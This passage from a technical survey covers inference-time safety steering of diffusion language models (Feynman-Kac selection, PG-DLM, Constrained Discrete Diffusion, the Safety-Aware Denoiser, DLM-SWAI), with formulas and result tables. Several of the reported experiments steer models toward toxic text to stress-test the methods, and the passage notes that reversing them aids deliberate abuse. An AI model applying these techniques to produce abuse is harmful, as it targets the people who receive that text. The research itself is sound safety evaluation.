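Strong guidance reduces the variety of the drafts. With γ = 10, each draw has a 98% chance of selecting draft A, and there is a 93% chance that all four survivors are copies of A, with the same words already committed. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. To give drafts time to develop, Singhal and colleagues compared them only every 20 steps of a 1,000-step process on MDLM.

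When the reward has a maximum, the weighting formula also gives a draft that reaches it early low weights from then on, because that draft can't improve further. Singhal and colleagues tried a version that uses each draft's highest reward estimate so far, which produced better but less varied images.

### Estimating the reward of an unfinished draft

The program can make the estimate in the second step in three ways. It can run an ordinary classifier on the model's current prediction of the finished text. It can sample several possible completions and average their exponentiated rewards, which better reflects how the draft might turn out. Or it can use a classifier trained on noisy drafts.

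None of these requires a gradient. The program can convert the prediction to plain text before scoring it, so the classifier can use a different tokenizer from the diffusion model, whereas SSD-LM and TESS 2 require the two to share one. The reward can even come from ordinary code instead of a neural network. Singhal and colleagues note that selection is harder with autoregressive models, because judging an unfinished text usually requires estimating the reward of the full text from its opening alone. A diffusion model predicts the full text at every step, although its early predictions are unreliable.

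### Why researchers steer towards toxicity

In the toxicity experiments, Singhal and colleagues steered the model to produce more toxic text. They used the 15 neutral openings from SSD-LM's sentiment tests and generated 20 continuations of each. MDLM's continuations were toxic only 0.3% of the time, or about one in 300. A drop from this rate to zero would be indistinguishable from chance, while an increase is easy to measure and shows that the method can find rare text. Singhal and colleagues also had developers in mind, who may want to find rare but dangerous behaviour before releasing a model. The same technique could help someone produce abuse deliberately.

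The table gives toxicity rates according to the classifier used for steering and a separate one. Perplexity comes from GPT-2 XL.

| Model and method | Steering classifier | Separate classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, no steering | 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.2 |
| SSD-LM, gradient guidance | 22.3% | 22.6% | 40.3 |
| SSD-LM, best of 8 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 23.0 |
| SSD-LM, Feynman-Kac, 8 drafts | 25.0% | 29.7% | 23.9 |
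| SSD-LM, Feynman-Kac, 8 drafts, trained reward | 39.0% | 38.0% | 26.9 |
| MDLM, no steering | 0.3% | 1.9% | 85.3 |
| MDLM, best of 8 | 3.7% | 10.8% | 84.6 |
| MDLM, Feynman-Kac, 4 drafts | 23.0% | 29.0% | 81.0 |
| MDLM, Feynman-Kac, 8 drafts | 53.4% | 48.3% | 74.3 |
| MDLM, Feynman-Kac, 8 drafts, more completions | 64.7% | 51.7% | 82.9 |

Feynman-Kac steering produced toxic text far more often than best-of-n with the same number of drafts. On SSD-LM, it also beat gradient guidance, which raised perplexity by 74%, while selection barely changed perplexity. Selection only chooses among drafts the model generated normally, so it is less likely to produce the garbled text that strong gradient guidance can cause.

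It can still exploit a classifier's errors. In the last row, the program estimated rewards from 16 possible completions instead of four, which added 11.3 points according to the steering classifier but only 3.4 according to the separate one.

Success at producing toxic text does not directly show that the method makes a model safer. Reversing the sign of the reward is easy, but with neutral prompts nearly every draft is already acceptable. The experiment is more relevant to hostile prompts, where acceptable drafts may be as rare as toxic ones were here, but the 15 openings did not include that case.

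Singhal and colleagues also used Feynman-Kac steering to improve fluency. With GPT-2's perplexity as the reward, steering four drafts reduced MDLM's perplexity to 49.0, compared with 55.5 for the best of four independent drafts and 46.9 for the best of eight. In this test, steering four drafts therefore worked almost as well as choosing the best of eight independent ones. A larger version of GPT-2 graded the results, which may have favored the GPT-2 reward, but a simple reward based on three-word sequences lowered perplexity even further, to 40.3. GPT-2 Medium, an autoregressive model with about twice as many parameters as MDLM, scored 14.1 without steering.

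### What each extra draft costs

Every draft needs its own pass through the model at each denoising step, so computation grows in proportion to the number of drafts, k. With eight drafts and 1,000 steps, MDLM makes 8,000 passes to return one text. Comparing the drafts 50 times, with 16 completions per draft each time, adds 6,400 classifier calls.

Running the drafts in parallel saves some time. On an image model, four drafts took Singhal and colleagues 8.1 seconds, against 2.4 seconds for one and 20 seconds for gradient guidance. But parallel drafts use processor capacity that other users need. DiffusionGemma loses its speed advantage at around 32 simultaneous requests, and four users with eight drafts each would produce 32 sequences. Faster methods may work as well for safety. Yusuf and colleagues report that on MDLM, their Safety-Aware Denoiser matched the unsafe output rate of eight-draft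 Feynman-Kac steering and ran about 29 times faster.

### Looking ahead before choosing

Feynman-Kac steering usually proposes each next step without considering the reward, then discards drafts that turn out badly. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, reduce this waste by trying several possible next steps for each draft. The program favours the candidates with the highest estimated reward, and uses the average estimate across all candidates to decide how many copies of the draft to make. A second version looks ahead before copying, so that two copies of a good draft can take different next steps.

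They also corrected an earlier nested algorithm by Uehara and colleagues (2025), which left out the previous estimate when calculating weights. In the four-draft example, this would be like giving A a weight of 0.90 instead of 0.90 / 0.50. Over many rounds, early success would count repeatedly, and adding more drafts would not remove the resulting bias.

With four drafts and eight candidates for each, the two nested versions made 39% and 40% of MDLM's 100-token continuations toxic, compared with 25% for ordinary Feynman-Kac steering and 2.2% for best-of-n. Part of this increase comes from extra computation, since the nested versions score 32 candidates at each step.

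The effect weakened as the text got longer. With eight drafts, the ordinary method produced toxic text 57% of the time when the classifier judged 50 tokens, 40% at 100 tokens and 29% at 300. The rate for the version that looks ahead before copying fell less, from 68% to 47%. Most published tests of these methods use 50-token texts, so they may overstate how well selection works on answers of normal length.

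### Refining a whole trajectory

Feynman-Kac steering goes through the denoising process once. PG-DLM, short for particle Gibbs sampling for diffusion language models, goes through it repeatedly. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, start by generating one text and saving every intermediate draft as a reference trajectory. Each iteration then has three parts:

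1. The program starts k − 1 new drafts alongside the saved one.
2. At each comparison it selects among all k. New drafts can become copies of the reference at that stage and continue differently, but the reference itself stays fixed.
3. At the end it picks one of the k trajectories, favouring those with a high reward, as the next reference.

This lets a standard masked model recover from a committed mistake. If the finished reference contains an insult, a new draft can start from an earlier stage, when that position was still masked, and fill it with a different word. The method generates n = m × k drafts in total, where m is the number of iterations.

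In the main experiment, LLaDA-8B-Instruct answered school math problems from GSM8K, and a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored its reasoning. With a budget of 16 drafts, PG-DLM reached 93.25% accuracy and Feynman-Kac steering reached 92.32%. An adaptive version, which stops as soon as an answer's reward passes a threshold, reached 90.07% with an average of 2.9 drafts, while Feynman-Kac steering reached 88.55% with four. The adaptive version would suit a safety filter, because most ordinary requests would pass on the first attempt and only difficult ones would need extra computation.

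The toxicity tests were less informative. Dang and colleagues again steered towards toxicity, using 300 texts of up to 50 tokens. With 16 drafts on LLaDA-8B-Base, 9.0% of texts were toxic with best-of-n, 43.2% with Feynman-Kac steering and 48.3% with PG-DLM. With four drafts, PG-DLM did slightly worse than Feynman-Kac steering (8.3% against 9.0%) because it reserves one of the four places for the reference. All these tests used a single iteration, so they did not show the effect of the repeated refinement that distinguishes PG-DLM.

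Some of the clearest evidence on text that a model is easier to steer when it can revise committed tokens comes from Dang and colleagues, although they steered towards toxicity. They ran PG-DLM on MDLM with its standard sampler and with ReMDM, which can mask tokens again after filling them in. With 16 drafts and rewards estimated from random completions, the toxicity rate was 26.8% with the standard sampler and 84.8% with ReMDM. With a more accurate way of estimating rewards, the rates were 78.8% and 91.1%.

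Dang and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, generating more drafts with fewer denoising steps generally did better than generating fewer drafts with more steps. This may not hold for every safety requirement, because with fewer steps the model fills more positions at once, which makes accidental combinations such as "drop dead" more common.

### Constrained Discrete Diffusion

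Selection makes unwanted text less likely but sets no limit on it. Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) try to set one in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (CDD). After a denoising step, CDD replaces the model's predictions with the closest set of predictions whose decoded text, formed by taking the most probable token at each position, stays below a chosen toxicity score.

CDD measures closeness by KL divergence:

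KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. Suppose the model predicts "rude" with probability 0.60, "kind" with 0.30 and "idiotic" with 0.10, and only "kind" satisfies the constraint. The closest acceptable prediction gives "rude" and "kind" 0.45 each, with the tie going to "kind", and leaves "idiotic" at 0.10. Its divergence is 0.05. Swapping the probabilities of "rude" and "kind" would also satisfy the constraint, but with a divergence of 0.21.

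With thousands of possible tokens at each of 100 positions, the program has to search for the closest acceptable prediction by following gradients. Decoding blocks the gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the most probable token the same. CDD therefore replaces decoding with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation:

relaxed value(token) ∝ exp((log p(token) + ξ) / T)

Here ξ is random noise drawn separately for each token, and T is a temperature. Without the noise, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.1, the first token gets 99.9%. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token, while the weights still change smoothly with p. The noise makes the leading token vary from draw to draw, according to the model's probabilities.

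The program then minimises a combined cost, called an augmented Lagrangian:

KL(original ‖ corrected) + λ × excess + (μ / 2) × excess²

The excess is the amount by which the toxicity score is above the threshold, or zero if the text passes. In the toxicity experiment, λ starts at 0 and μ at 1. After up to ten gradient steps, the program updates both:

λ ← λ + μ × excess

μ ← the smaller of α × μ and a fixed maximum

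The factor α is greater than 1, so the penalty keeps rising while the text fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the text still scores 0.65, an excess of 0.40. The penalty is initially 0.08. If α is 2, the updates set λ to 0.40 and μ to 2, which raises the penalty for the same excess to 0.32. The cycle repeats until the decoded text passes, up to 1,000 times. Starting with a low penalty lets the program look for a small correction before it forces a large one.

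### CDD's toxicity results

Cardei and colleagues applied CDD to MDLM, using 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that had toxicity scores above 0.5. These are more likely to lead to toxic continuations than the neutral openings used in most earlier tests. The toxicity classifier was a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model trained on Jigsaw's comment data, about 12 times the size of the MDLM model it controlled. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to rate coherence from 0 to 100. The last three columns give the share of texts above each toxicity threshold.

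| Method | Size | Perplexity, mean / median | Coherence | Above 0.25 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 18.8 / 18.0 | 42.7 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 124M | 46.4 / 34.1 | 18.9 | 16.1% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 2 | 124M | 26.5 / 18.8 | 41.8 | 31.5% | 19.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 9 | 124M | 81.8 / 19.2 | 38.9 | 30.6% | 19.6% | 11.7% |
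| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 15.7 / 14.6 | 57.1 | 34.9% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| MDLM | 110M | 46.7 / 39.8 | 20.0 | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| CDD, threshold 0.25 | 110M | 61.6 / 45.4 | 20.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CDD, threshold 0.50 | 110M | 59.4 / 44.2 | 20.3 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CDD, threshold 0.75 | 110M | 54.9 / 43.5 | 20.9 | – | – | 0% |

CDD met every threshold on every text. At the strictest threshold, mean perplexity rose by 32% and median perplexity by 14%, so the correction damaged a minority of texts much more than the rest. Coherence stayed about the same, but MDLM's score was only 20, so it could not have fallen much. Plain GPT-2 scored twice as high, and even with FUDGE its text remained far more coherent than CDD's.

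The autoregressive baselines were weak. FUDGE hardly reduced toxicity at any strength from 1 to 9, so this version of it was probably ineffective. PPLM had already done poorly in the Cornell group's tests, and the comparison leaves out DExperts and GeDi, which did much better in those tests.

Cardei and colleagues measured running time separately, with MDLM limited to 100 denoising steps and texts of 1,024 tokens. Times are in seconds, and the last column compares each method's mean time with its own base model's.

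| Method | Mean time | Median time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.3 | 10.3 | – |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 878.5 | 869.7 | 85× |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 2 | 1,387.3 | 1,387.0 | 135× |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 9 | 1,481.9 | 1,480.3 | 144× |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | – |
| MDLM | 4.6 | 4.5 | – |
| CDD, threshold 0.25 | 401.2 | 9.7 | 87× |
| CDD, threshold 0.50 | 230.9 | 9.6 | 50× |
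| CDD, threshold 0.75 | 63.7 | 9.6 | 14× |

CDD added the least relative overhead of the methods compared at the two looser thresholds, but at 0.25 its relative increase was slightly larger than PPLM's, although the paper describes CDD as adding the least overhead. CDD's mean and median run times also differ greatly. At the strictest threshold, three quarters of the runs finished within 11.7 seconds, so the slowest quarter must have averaged at least 26 minutes. In a test on 200 prompts, larger gradient steps cut the mean time from 259 to 96 seconds but raised mean perplexity from 54.0 to 74.7.

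### Testing the claim of zero violations

Cardei and colleagues measured toxicity with the same GPT-Neo classifier that CDD used to correct the text. CDD keeps changing its predictions until that classifier gives a passing score, so a violation rate of zero mainly shows that the search succeeded, not that a person or another classifier would find every text acceptable. SSD-LM's sentiment scores and the three highest toxicity rates in Singhal and colleagues' tests were lower on a separate classifier, and CDD searches for a passing score more aggressively than either method. The choice of classifier also favoured CDD over PPLM and FUDGE, which used their own classifiers.

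The molecule experiment was a fairer test. Cardei and colleagues required molecules to be easy to synthesise. They steered generation with a model trained to approximate a standard difficulty score, and graded the results with a separate program. CDD again had no violations at any of the four thresholds. At the strictest threshold, it produced 353 valid molecules, compared with 895 for the unconstrained model.

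CDD also had no violations of rules that a program can check exactly, such as placing a given word third from the end of a sentence. Unconstrained MDLM broke such rules 97.5% of the time. Because these rules specify the required word, the program could raise that word's probability directly. An operator could ban specific phrases in a similar way. Toxicity has no such exact check, so CDD can only be as reliable as the classifier it uses instead.

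The theoretical guarantee does not cover toxicity either. Cardei and colleagues state that CDD is certain to stay within the limits when the acceptable set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable predictions is also acceptable. Toxicity limits can fail this test even with two words:

| Prediction | First word | Second word | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "drop" 90%, "play" 10% | "by" 55%, "dead" 45% | "drop by" |
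| 2 | "drop" 45%, "play" 55% | "by" 10%, "dead" 90% | "play dead" |
| Average of 1 and 2 | "drop" 67.5%, "play" 32.5% | "by" 32.5%, "dead" 67.5% | "drop dead" |

The formal theorem makes a weaker assumption, called prox-regularity, which requires every prediction near the acceptable set to have a single closest acceptable point. The same example violates it, because a prediction with "drop" and "dead" both at 51% is equally close to "drop by" and "play dead", and the tie remains however near to 50% the two equal probabilities are. Even where the theorem applies, it only shows that the distance to the acceptable set shrinks at each step, apart from a small error.

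The evidence that CDD limits toxicity is therefore experimental. Zero violations in 1,000 texts is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3% on similar prompts, as measured by the same classifier.

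## Steering away from unsafe examples and words

Unlike CDD, two methods from 2026 need no classifier during generation. Yusuf and colleagues' Safety-Aware Denoiser uses a list of unsafe texts and lowers the probability of words typical of those texts. DLM-SWAI uses a fixed score for every word in the vocabulary.

### Subtracting the unsafe prediction

The Safety-Aware Denoiser adapts a method for images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that a model trained on both safe and unsafe data makes predictions that blend the two. If π is the probability that the current draft comes from an unsafe example, then

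model = (1 − π) × safe + π × unsafe

Here "model" is the ordinary prediction. "Safe" and "unsafe" are the predictions of an ideal model that had seen only safe or only unsafe data. Solving for the safe prediction gives

safe = model + β × (model − unsafe), with β = π / (1 − π)

So β is the odds that the draft is unsafe. The NOT operator of Koulischer and colleagues uses the same factor but gets the unsafe prediction from the model itself instead of from examples.

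Suppose one in five of the texts a draft could become is unsafe. At the next position, "idiotic" has a probability of 60% in the unsafe texts and 10% in the safe ones. The model therefore gives it a probability of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. With β = 0.25, the identity gives 20% + 0.25 × (20% − 60%) = 10%, which is the safe prediction.

Computing β exactly is impractical because it requires comparing the draft with all the safe training data at every step. Kim and colleagues replaced it with a measure of how closely the draft resembles a set of unsafe images, multiplied by a tuned constant. In their test on a two-dimensional toy dataset, halving the correct β left some samples in the unsafe region, while doubling it also kept samples out of the harmless area around that region.

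### From images to words

For text, the operator supplies a list of unsafe passages, typically 500 to 1,000. At each guided step, the program compares the draft with every passage on the list, position by position. Each position contributes a factor:

- 1 − α if the draft has a mask there,
- α × (1 − g) if the draft and the passage have the same token,
- α × g if their tokens differ.

As before, α is the share of tokens that the noise schedule leaves visible. The constant g is about 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 50,000. In the exact formula, g is zero, but then a single different word would rule out a passage, and after a few steps none would be left.

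The program scores each passage by the geometric mean of these factors. It then averages the passages in the list, weighted by their scores, to get an unsafe prediction. A word's unsafe probability at a position is therefore the total weight of the passages that have that word there. β is the plain average of the scores multiplied by a tuned constant η.

With estimates in place of exact values, the identity can produce impossible probabilities. If the program sets β to 1 in the example above, "idiotic" gets 20% + (20% − 60%), or −20%. Yusuf and colleagues therefore apply the correction to log-probabilities:

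log p(guided) = log p(model) + β × (log p(model) − log p(unsafe)) + constant

This is the formula for steering away from an unwanted prompt, with the list in place of the prompt. For "idiotic", it gives 0.2 × (0.2 / 0.6) = 0.067. Suppose the only alternative is "kind", with a probability of 0.8 from the model and 0.4 from the list. The formula then gives 0.8 × (0.8 / 0.4) = 1.6 for "kind". Dividing both results by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the probability of "idiotic" falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

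| β | "idiotic", original identity | "idiotic", log form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | −20% | 4% |

The log form always gives valid probabilities, but it no longer matches the identity. At β = 0.25, the correct value in this example, it leaves "idiotic" at 14% instead of 10%.

Taking the geometric mean keeps the scores from shrinking to zero, but it also makes the program much less sensitive to matches. In a 100-token passage, changing one mismatch to a match multiplies the passage's weight by 1.11, whereas with the plain product it would multiply the weight by about 50,000. Even if all 25 visible words in a draft match one passage, that passage gets only 15 times the weight of a passage with no matches, or about 1.5% of the total in a list of 1,000. The unsafe prediction therefore stays close to a count of how often each word occurs at each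 position across the list.

The strength of the push doesn't depend much on the draft's content either. The push is strongest when the draft is all masks and has no content to judge, because every passage then scores 1 and β equals η. Once a quarter of the draft is visible, a passage with no matches scores about 0.04.

The exact β would start at the odds that the prompt leads to unsafe text, which are about 0.6 for a prompt that does so 38% of the time and close to zero for a harmless request. The program starts from the same β for both. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the safe side of the odds, so it cannot distinguish a draft that resembles the unsafe list from one that resembles everything. For the same reason, operators have to retune η for each model and each list.

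### Results on toxic openings

Yusuf and colleagues tested the method on MDLM and on the base version of LLaDA, using openings from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores of at least 0.8. They applied the correction only during the first quarter of the denoising steps. They used Llama Guard to evaluate the continuations.

They tried lists from RealToxicityPrompts itself, ToxiGen (a collection of machine-written hate speech), and BeaverTails (a set of questions and answers with safety labels).

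| Source of the list | Unsafe outputs, MDLM | Unsafe outputs, LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.4% | 19.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 16.0% |

Even with the best list, about 85% of MDLM's unsafe outputs and 75% of LLaDA's remained. That list came from the same dataset as the prompts, an advantage operators cannot count on because they do not know where future hostile prompts will come from.

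On MDLM, the three lists gave results within a point of each other, and the size of the list mattered more, although Yusuf and colleagues describe the choice of list as the most important design decision. In a separate test, 37.8% of outputs were unsafe without guidance, 34.8% with 100 passages, 31.2% with 1,000, and 32.8% with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues attribute the increase at 5,000 to each additional passage taking weight away from the relevant ones.

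The effect also varied by type of harm. Defamation, the most common category in MDLM's output, fell from 8.4% of texts to 2.0%, and hate speech fell from 2.0% to 0.6%. Sexual content involving children hardly changed (2.8% to 2.6%). These results are best cases, because each comes from the setting that worked best for that category.

The method adds modest overhead. On LLaDA, guiding 64 of 256 steps reduced throughput by 18%, and guiding 192 reduced it by 37%. Increasing the list from 100 to 5,000 passages changed throughput by at most 2.3%, because the language model accounts for most of the running time. Guiding more steps made the text worse with little or no gain in safety, and guidance that started after the first quarter of the steps had little effect.

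### Comparison with best-of-n and Feynman-Kac steering

Yusuf and colleagues also compared their method with two forms of selection on MDLM, using 100 toxic openings.

| Method | Unsafe outputs | Perplexity | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 42% | 49.0 | 15 minutes |
| Best of 8 | 38% | 51.3 | 2.0 hours |
| Feynman-Kac, 4 drafts | 39% | 43.5 | 4.4 hours |
| Feynman-Kac, 8 drafts | 32% | 42.6 | 8.7 hours |
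| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 33% | 34.6 | 18 minutes |

The difference in running time is large and clear. The safety results are much less certain because, with 100 prompts, each percentage point is one text. The Denoiser's improvement over no guidance is nine texts, which could be due to chance.

Best-of-n also did surprisingly badly. Picking the best of eight drafts cut the unsafe rate by only about a tenth, whereas picking the best of four cut toxicity by about two thirds in Avrahami and Nachmani's test on LLaDA.

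A larger test by the same group supports these doubts. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) generated 32-token continuations of 600 openings with the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, using three random seeds. They measured perplexity on a separate set of harmless openings. The table includes SADDER, their new variant of the Denoiser.

| Method | Unsafe, LLaDA | Perplexity, LLaDA | Unsafe, Dream | Perplexity, Dream | Model passes |
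|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.6% | 17.5 | 46.8% | 15.5 | 32 |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 32.4% | 30.0 | 33.4% | 23.3 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 35.9% | 18.1 | 32 |
| Best of 8 | 19.0% | 19.5 | 24.6% | 16.9 | 256 |
| Feynman-Kac, 8 drafts | 20.6% | 18.2 | 25.1% | 15.7 | 256 |

Here both forms of selection were considerably safer than the Denoiser and hardly affected harmless text, but they used eight times as many passes through the model. On prompts from BeaverTails, the Denoiser left 27.1% of LLaDA's outputs and 22.7% of Dream's unsafe, which was better than Feynman-Kac steering, at 28.2% and 27.8%. Best-of-eight was still safer than both, at 18.6% and 20.0%. The Denoiser is therefore a reasonable choice for an operator who can generate only one draft.

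The larger test also revealed a drawback that the first paper had missed. In the first paper, Yusuf and colleagues concluded from nearly unchanged BERTScores that guidance did not harm ordinary text. In the second, BERTScore on LLaDA again barely changed, from 84.65 to 83.92, but perplexity on harmless openings rose by 71%. A rise that large suggests real damage that BERTScore is too coarse to detect. Such damage would be expected, because the method starts with the same push whether or not the prompt is hostile.

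SADDER tries to limit this damage by correcting only the positions where the model's internal activations are closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones. This kept perplexity on harmless text much closer to normal. However, compared with correcting the same number of positions at random, choosing positions this way lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate by 3.3 points on RealToxicityPrompts but raised Dream's by 3.4 points on BeaverTails.

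The follow-up also gives toxicity results for models that use uniform noise, where any token can still change at any step. On UDLM, with 300 openings, the Denoiser reduced unsafe outputs from 68.5% to 47.4% at its best setting, while best-of-n did not help. The Denoiser's relative reduction of 31% is close to the 29% on Dream, a masked model. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models and test conditions differed, but it shows no sign of the large advantage for uniform noise that Schiff and colleagues found on molecules.

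### Memorised text

The list can also consist of training texts that a model should not reproduce, such as private or copyrighted passages. To test this, Yusuf and colleagues fine-tuned MDLM on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 630 passes over the data. They gave the model the first 90% of a training text and compared its continuation with the original. The average overlap between ten-word stretches fell only slightly, from 18.6% to 16.1% at a high guidance strength.

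A second test measured exact recovery of the hidden part of a training text. The table shows the share of texts for which an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have at least a 50% chance of recovering all the hidden tokens.

| Hidden tokens | No guidance | With the Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, scattered | 62.2% | 11.0% |
| 5%, scattered | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| 3%, scattered | 100% | 100% |
| 5%, consecutive | 2.2% | 0% |
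| 3%, consecutive | 20.4% | 1.0% |

The results of the two tests are compatible because one wrong token prevents exact recovery, while a near copy still raises the overlap score. The Denoiser often stops the model from reproducing a passage word for word but still lets it write something similar. When only 3% of the tokens are missing and they are scattered, guidance makes no difference because the surrounding words so strongly determine the answer.

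### How much of the guarantee survives

The abstract of the first paper describes the method as steering text towards "provably safe regions of the text space". In their discussion of limitations, Yusuf and colleagues state that the method "is not a safety certificate". The proof covers the exact identity, and the working program departs from it in six ways:

- The language model only approximates the ideal prediction.
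- A list of at most a few thousand passages stands in for all unsafe text.
- The matching score tolerates mismatches and averages over length, so it is no longer a probability.
- β measures only resemblance to unsafe text, and a tuned constant replaces the rest of the formula.
- The correction applies to log-probabilities instead of probabilities.
- Guidance stops after the early steps.

Yusuf and colleagues did not derive a limit on the error these changes introduce. In their experiments, raising η beyond a certain point made the output less safe again, which suggests that the error can be large. In the follow-up, they state that the implementation offers no theoretical safety guarantee.

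A masked sampler that fills two positions in one step can still produce unsafe text even with the exact identity, because the identity gives a separate prediction for each position. Two words that are harmless on their own can combine into "drop dead".

### A fixed score for every word

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, use an even simpler signal. Before the model writes anything, they count how often each token occurs in two collections of text, such as non-toxic and toxic comments. The log-odds of a token in one collection is

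log( (c + a) / (N + A − c − a) )

where c is the token's count, N is the total number of tokens, a is a small allowance for rare tokens, and A is the sum of these allowances. The token's score is the difference between its log-odds in the two collections, divided by an estimate of the statistical error:

score = (log-odds in wanted text − log-odds in other text) / √( 1/(c + a) + 1/(c′ + a) )

Here c′ is the count in the other text. Suppose a word occurs 40 times in 100,000 non-toxic tokens and 10 times in 100,000 toxic ones. Ignoring the small allowance, the difference in log-odds is about 1.39 and the error is 0.35, so the score is 3.9. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, the score would be 12.4. The score grows with the size of the collection because it reflects how certain the association is as well as how strong it is.

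While the model writes, the program adds the score to the logit of that token at every masked position and at every step:

new logit = old logit + λ × score

The score ranges from −8 to 8. An and Han used a strength λ of 0.7 for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream. At 0.7, the largest boost multiplies a word's odds against a neutral word by *e*^5.6, or about 270. The program needs no gradient or extra pass through the model, since it only does a table lookup and an addition.

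A similar bias works in autoregressive models, where it affects one token at a time. In LLaDA and Dream, it also affects which positions the model fills first, because the sampler starts with the positions where the model is most confident. Suppose the top word at one position is "the", with a probability of 60%, and the options at another are "kind" (45%), "rude" (35%) and "odd" (20%). Without steering, the sampler fills in "the" first. A bias of 2 for "kind" raises its probability to 86%, so the sampler fills in "kind" first and predicts the rest of the sentence around it. Words with the wanted attribute therefore tend to enter the draft early, when they can influence the most other words.

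### DLM-SWAI's results

An and Han tested both increasing and decreasing toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. Their baselines were a prompt that asks for the attribute and activation steering, which changes the model's internal state. They measured average toxicity with Perspective API.

| Method | Non-toxic outputs when steered to non-toxic | Average toxicity | Toxic outputs when steered to toxic | Average toxicity |
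|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 83.0% | 0.124 | 30.0% | 0.393 |
| Activation steering | 80.0% | 0.201 | 3.5% | 0.184 |
| DLM-SWAI | 92.5% | 0.146 | 15.4% | 0.244 |

DLM-SWAI produced the highest share of non-toxic outputs (92.5%), although the prompt led to a lower average toxicity. The table doesn't include the unsteered model, so the size of the improvement is unclear. When DLM-SWAI steered towards toxicity, 84.6% of outputs were still non-toxic. If the bias works in the intended direction both times, the unsteered model's rate lies between these two figures, and steering away from toxicity added at most eight percentage points.

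An and Han attribute the difference between the two directions to the models' training, which makes it harder to get them to write toxic text. Anyone can reverse the method by swapping the two collections of text, but this training is a small safeguard against such misuse. A simple prompt produced toxic text more effectively than DLM-SWAI, so the method adds little to what a malicious user can already do.

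Stronger steering soon ruins the text. At λ = 2.0, the largest boost multiplies a word's odds by almost nine million, enough to override nearly any prediction the model makes. When An and Han steered a question towards politeness at this strength, the output began "for you please for for you for you" and continued in the same way. Steering accuracy still rose with λ, so the measure of control again improved while the text became useless. An and Han chose 0.7 and 0.5 as the largest values of λ at which the two models still wrote coherently. At those settings, DLM-SWAI had lower perplexity than both baselines in five of six comparisons.

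The method works best when single words reveal the attribute. An and Han also steered the reading level of news articles, and the models easily reached the "elementary" level, which had 206 tokens with scores above 2. The "intermediate" level had only four such tokens and was much harder to reach. They did not publish the same analysis for toxicity, but the pattern suggests DLM-SWAI should be most effective against slurs and common insults, which have few other uses.

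### Harm in combinations of words

Much harmful text contains no suspicious words. Advice to mix bleach with ammonia for a cleaner bathroom is dangerous, yet every word in it also appears in safe cleaning advice. DLM-SWAI gives each word the same score in every context, so it cannot distinguish the dangerous advice from the safe advice. If it lowers the probability of "dead" because the word is common in threats, it does the same in a sentence about a dead battery.

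The Safety-Aware Denoiser works with whole passages, but it builds its unsafe prediction one position at a time, so it does not recognise combinations of words. If the list contains "drop dead" and "play dumb" at the same two positions, the prediction includes "drop" and "play" at the first position and "dead" and "dumb" at the second. The program then lowers the probability of "drop dumb" as much as that of "drop dead". Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of prediction cannot represent how the words of a passage depend on each other.

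In principle, the weights could restore some of that information. Once "drop" is in the draft, passages that have "drop" at that position should gain weight and make "dead" less likely. But the geometric mean removes most of this effect, because a single match in a 100-token passage raises that passage's weight by only 11%.

Matching by position can also miss a phrase when it starts at a different position. "You should just drop dead" and "I think you should just drop dead" contain the same insult, but no position holds the same word in both. A list would need a copy of the insult at every possible starting position to match it reliably.

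In the follow-up, Yusuf and colleagues found that safety at each position makes the whole text safe only if, once a position counts as safe, the word chosen there is uncorrelated with whether the rest of the text is safe. "Drop dead" breaks this condition because "drop" is harmless alone but makes "dead" hostile. Best-of-n and Feynman-Kac steering don't depend on the condition because they score whole drafts, which may partly explain why they left fewer unsafe texts on RealToxicityPrompts.

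## Steering through the model's hidden activations

A fixed word score is the same in every context, but a language model's activations can differ between two uses of the same word. At each layer, the model represents every token position as a vector (4,096 numbers in LLaDA). In a masked diffusion model, each vector depends on the whole prompt and draft. Activation steering changes these vectors while the model runs, without changing its weights.

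### Finding a direction

The usual method starts from two sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. A program runs the model on both sets, averages the activations for each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction v of length 1:
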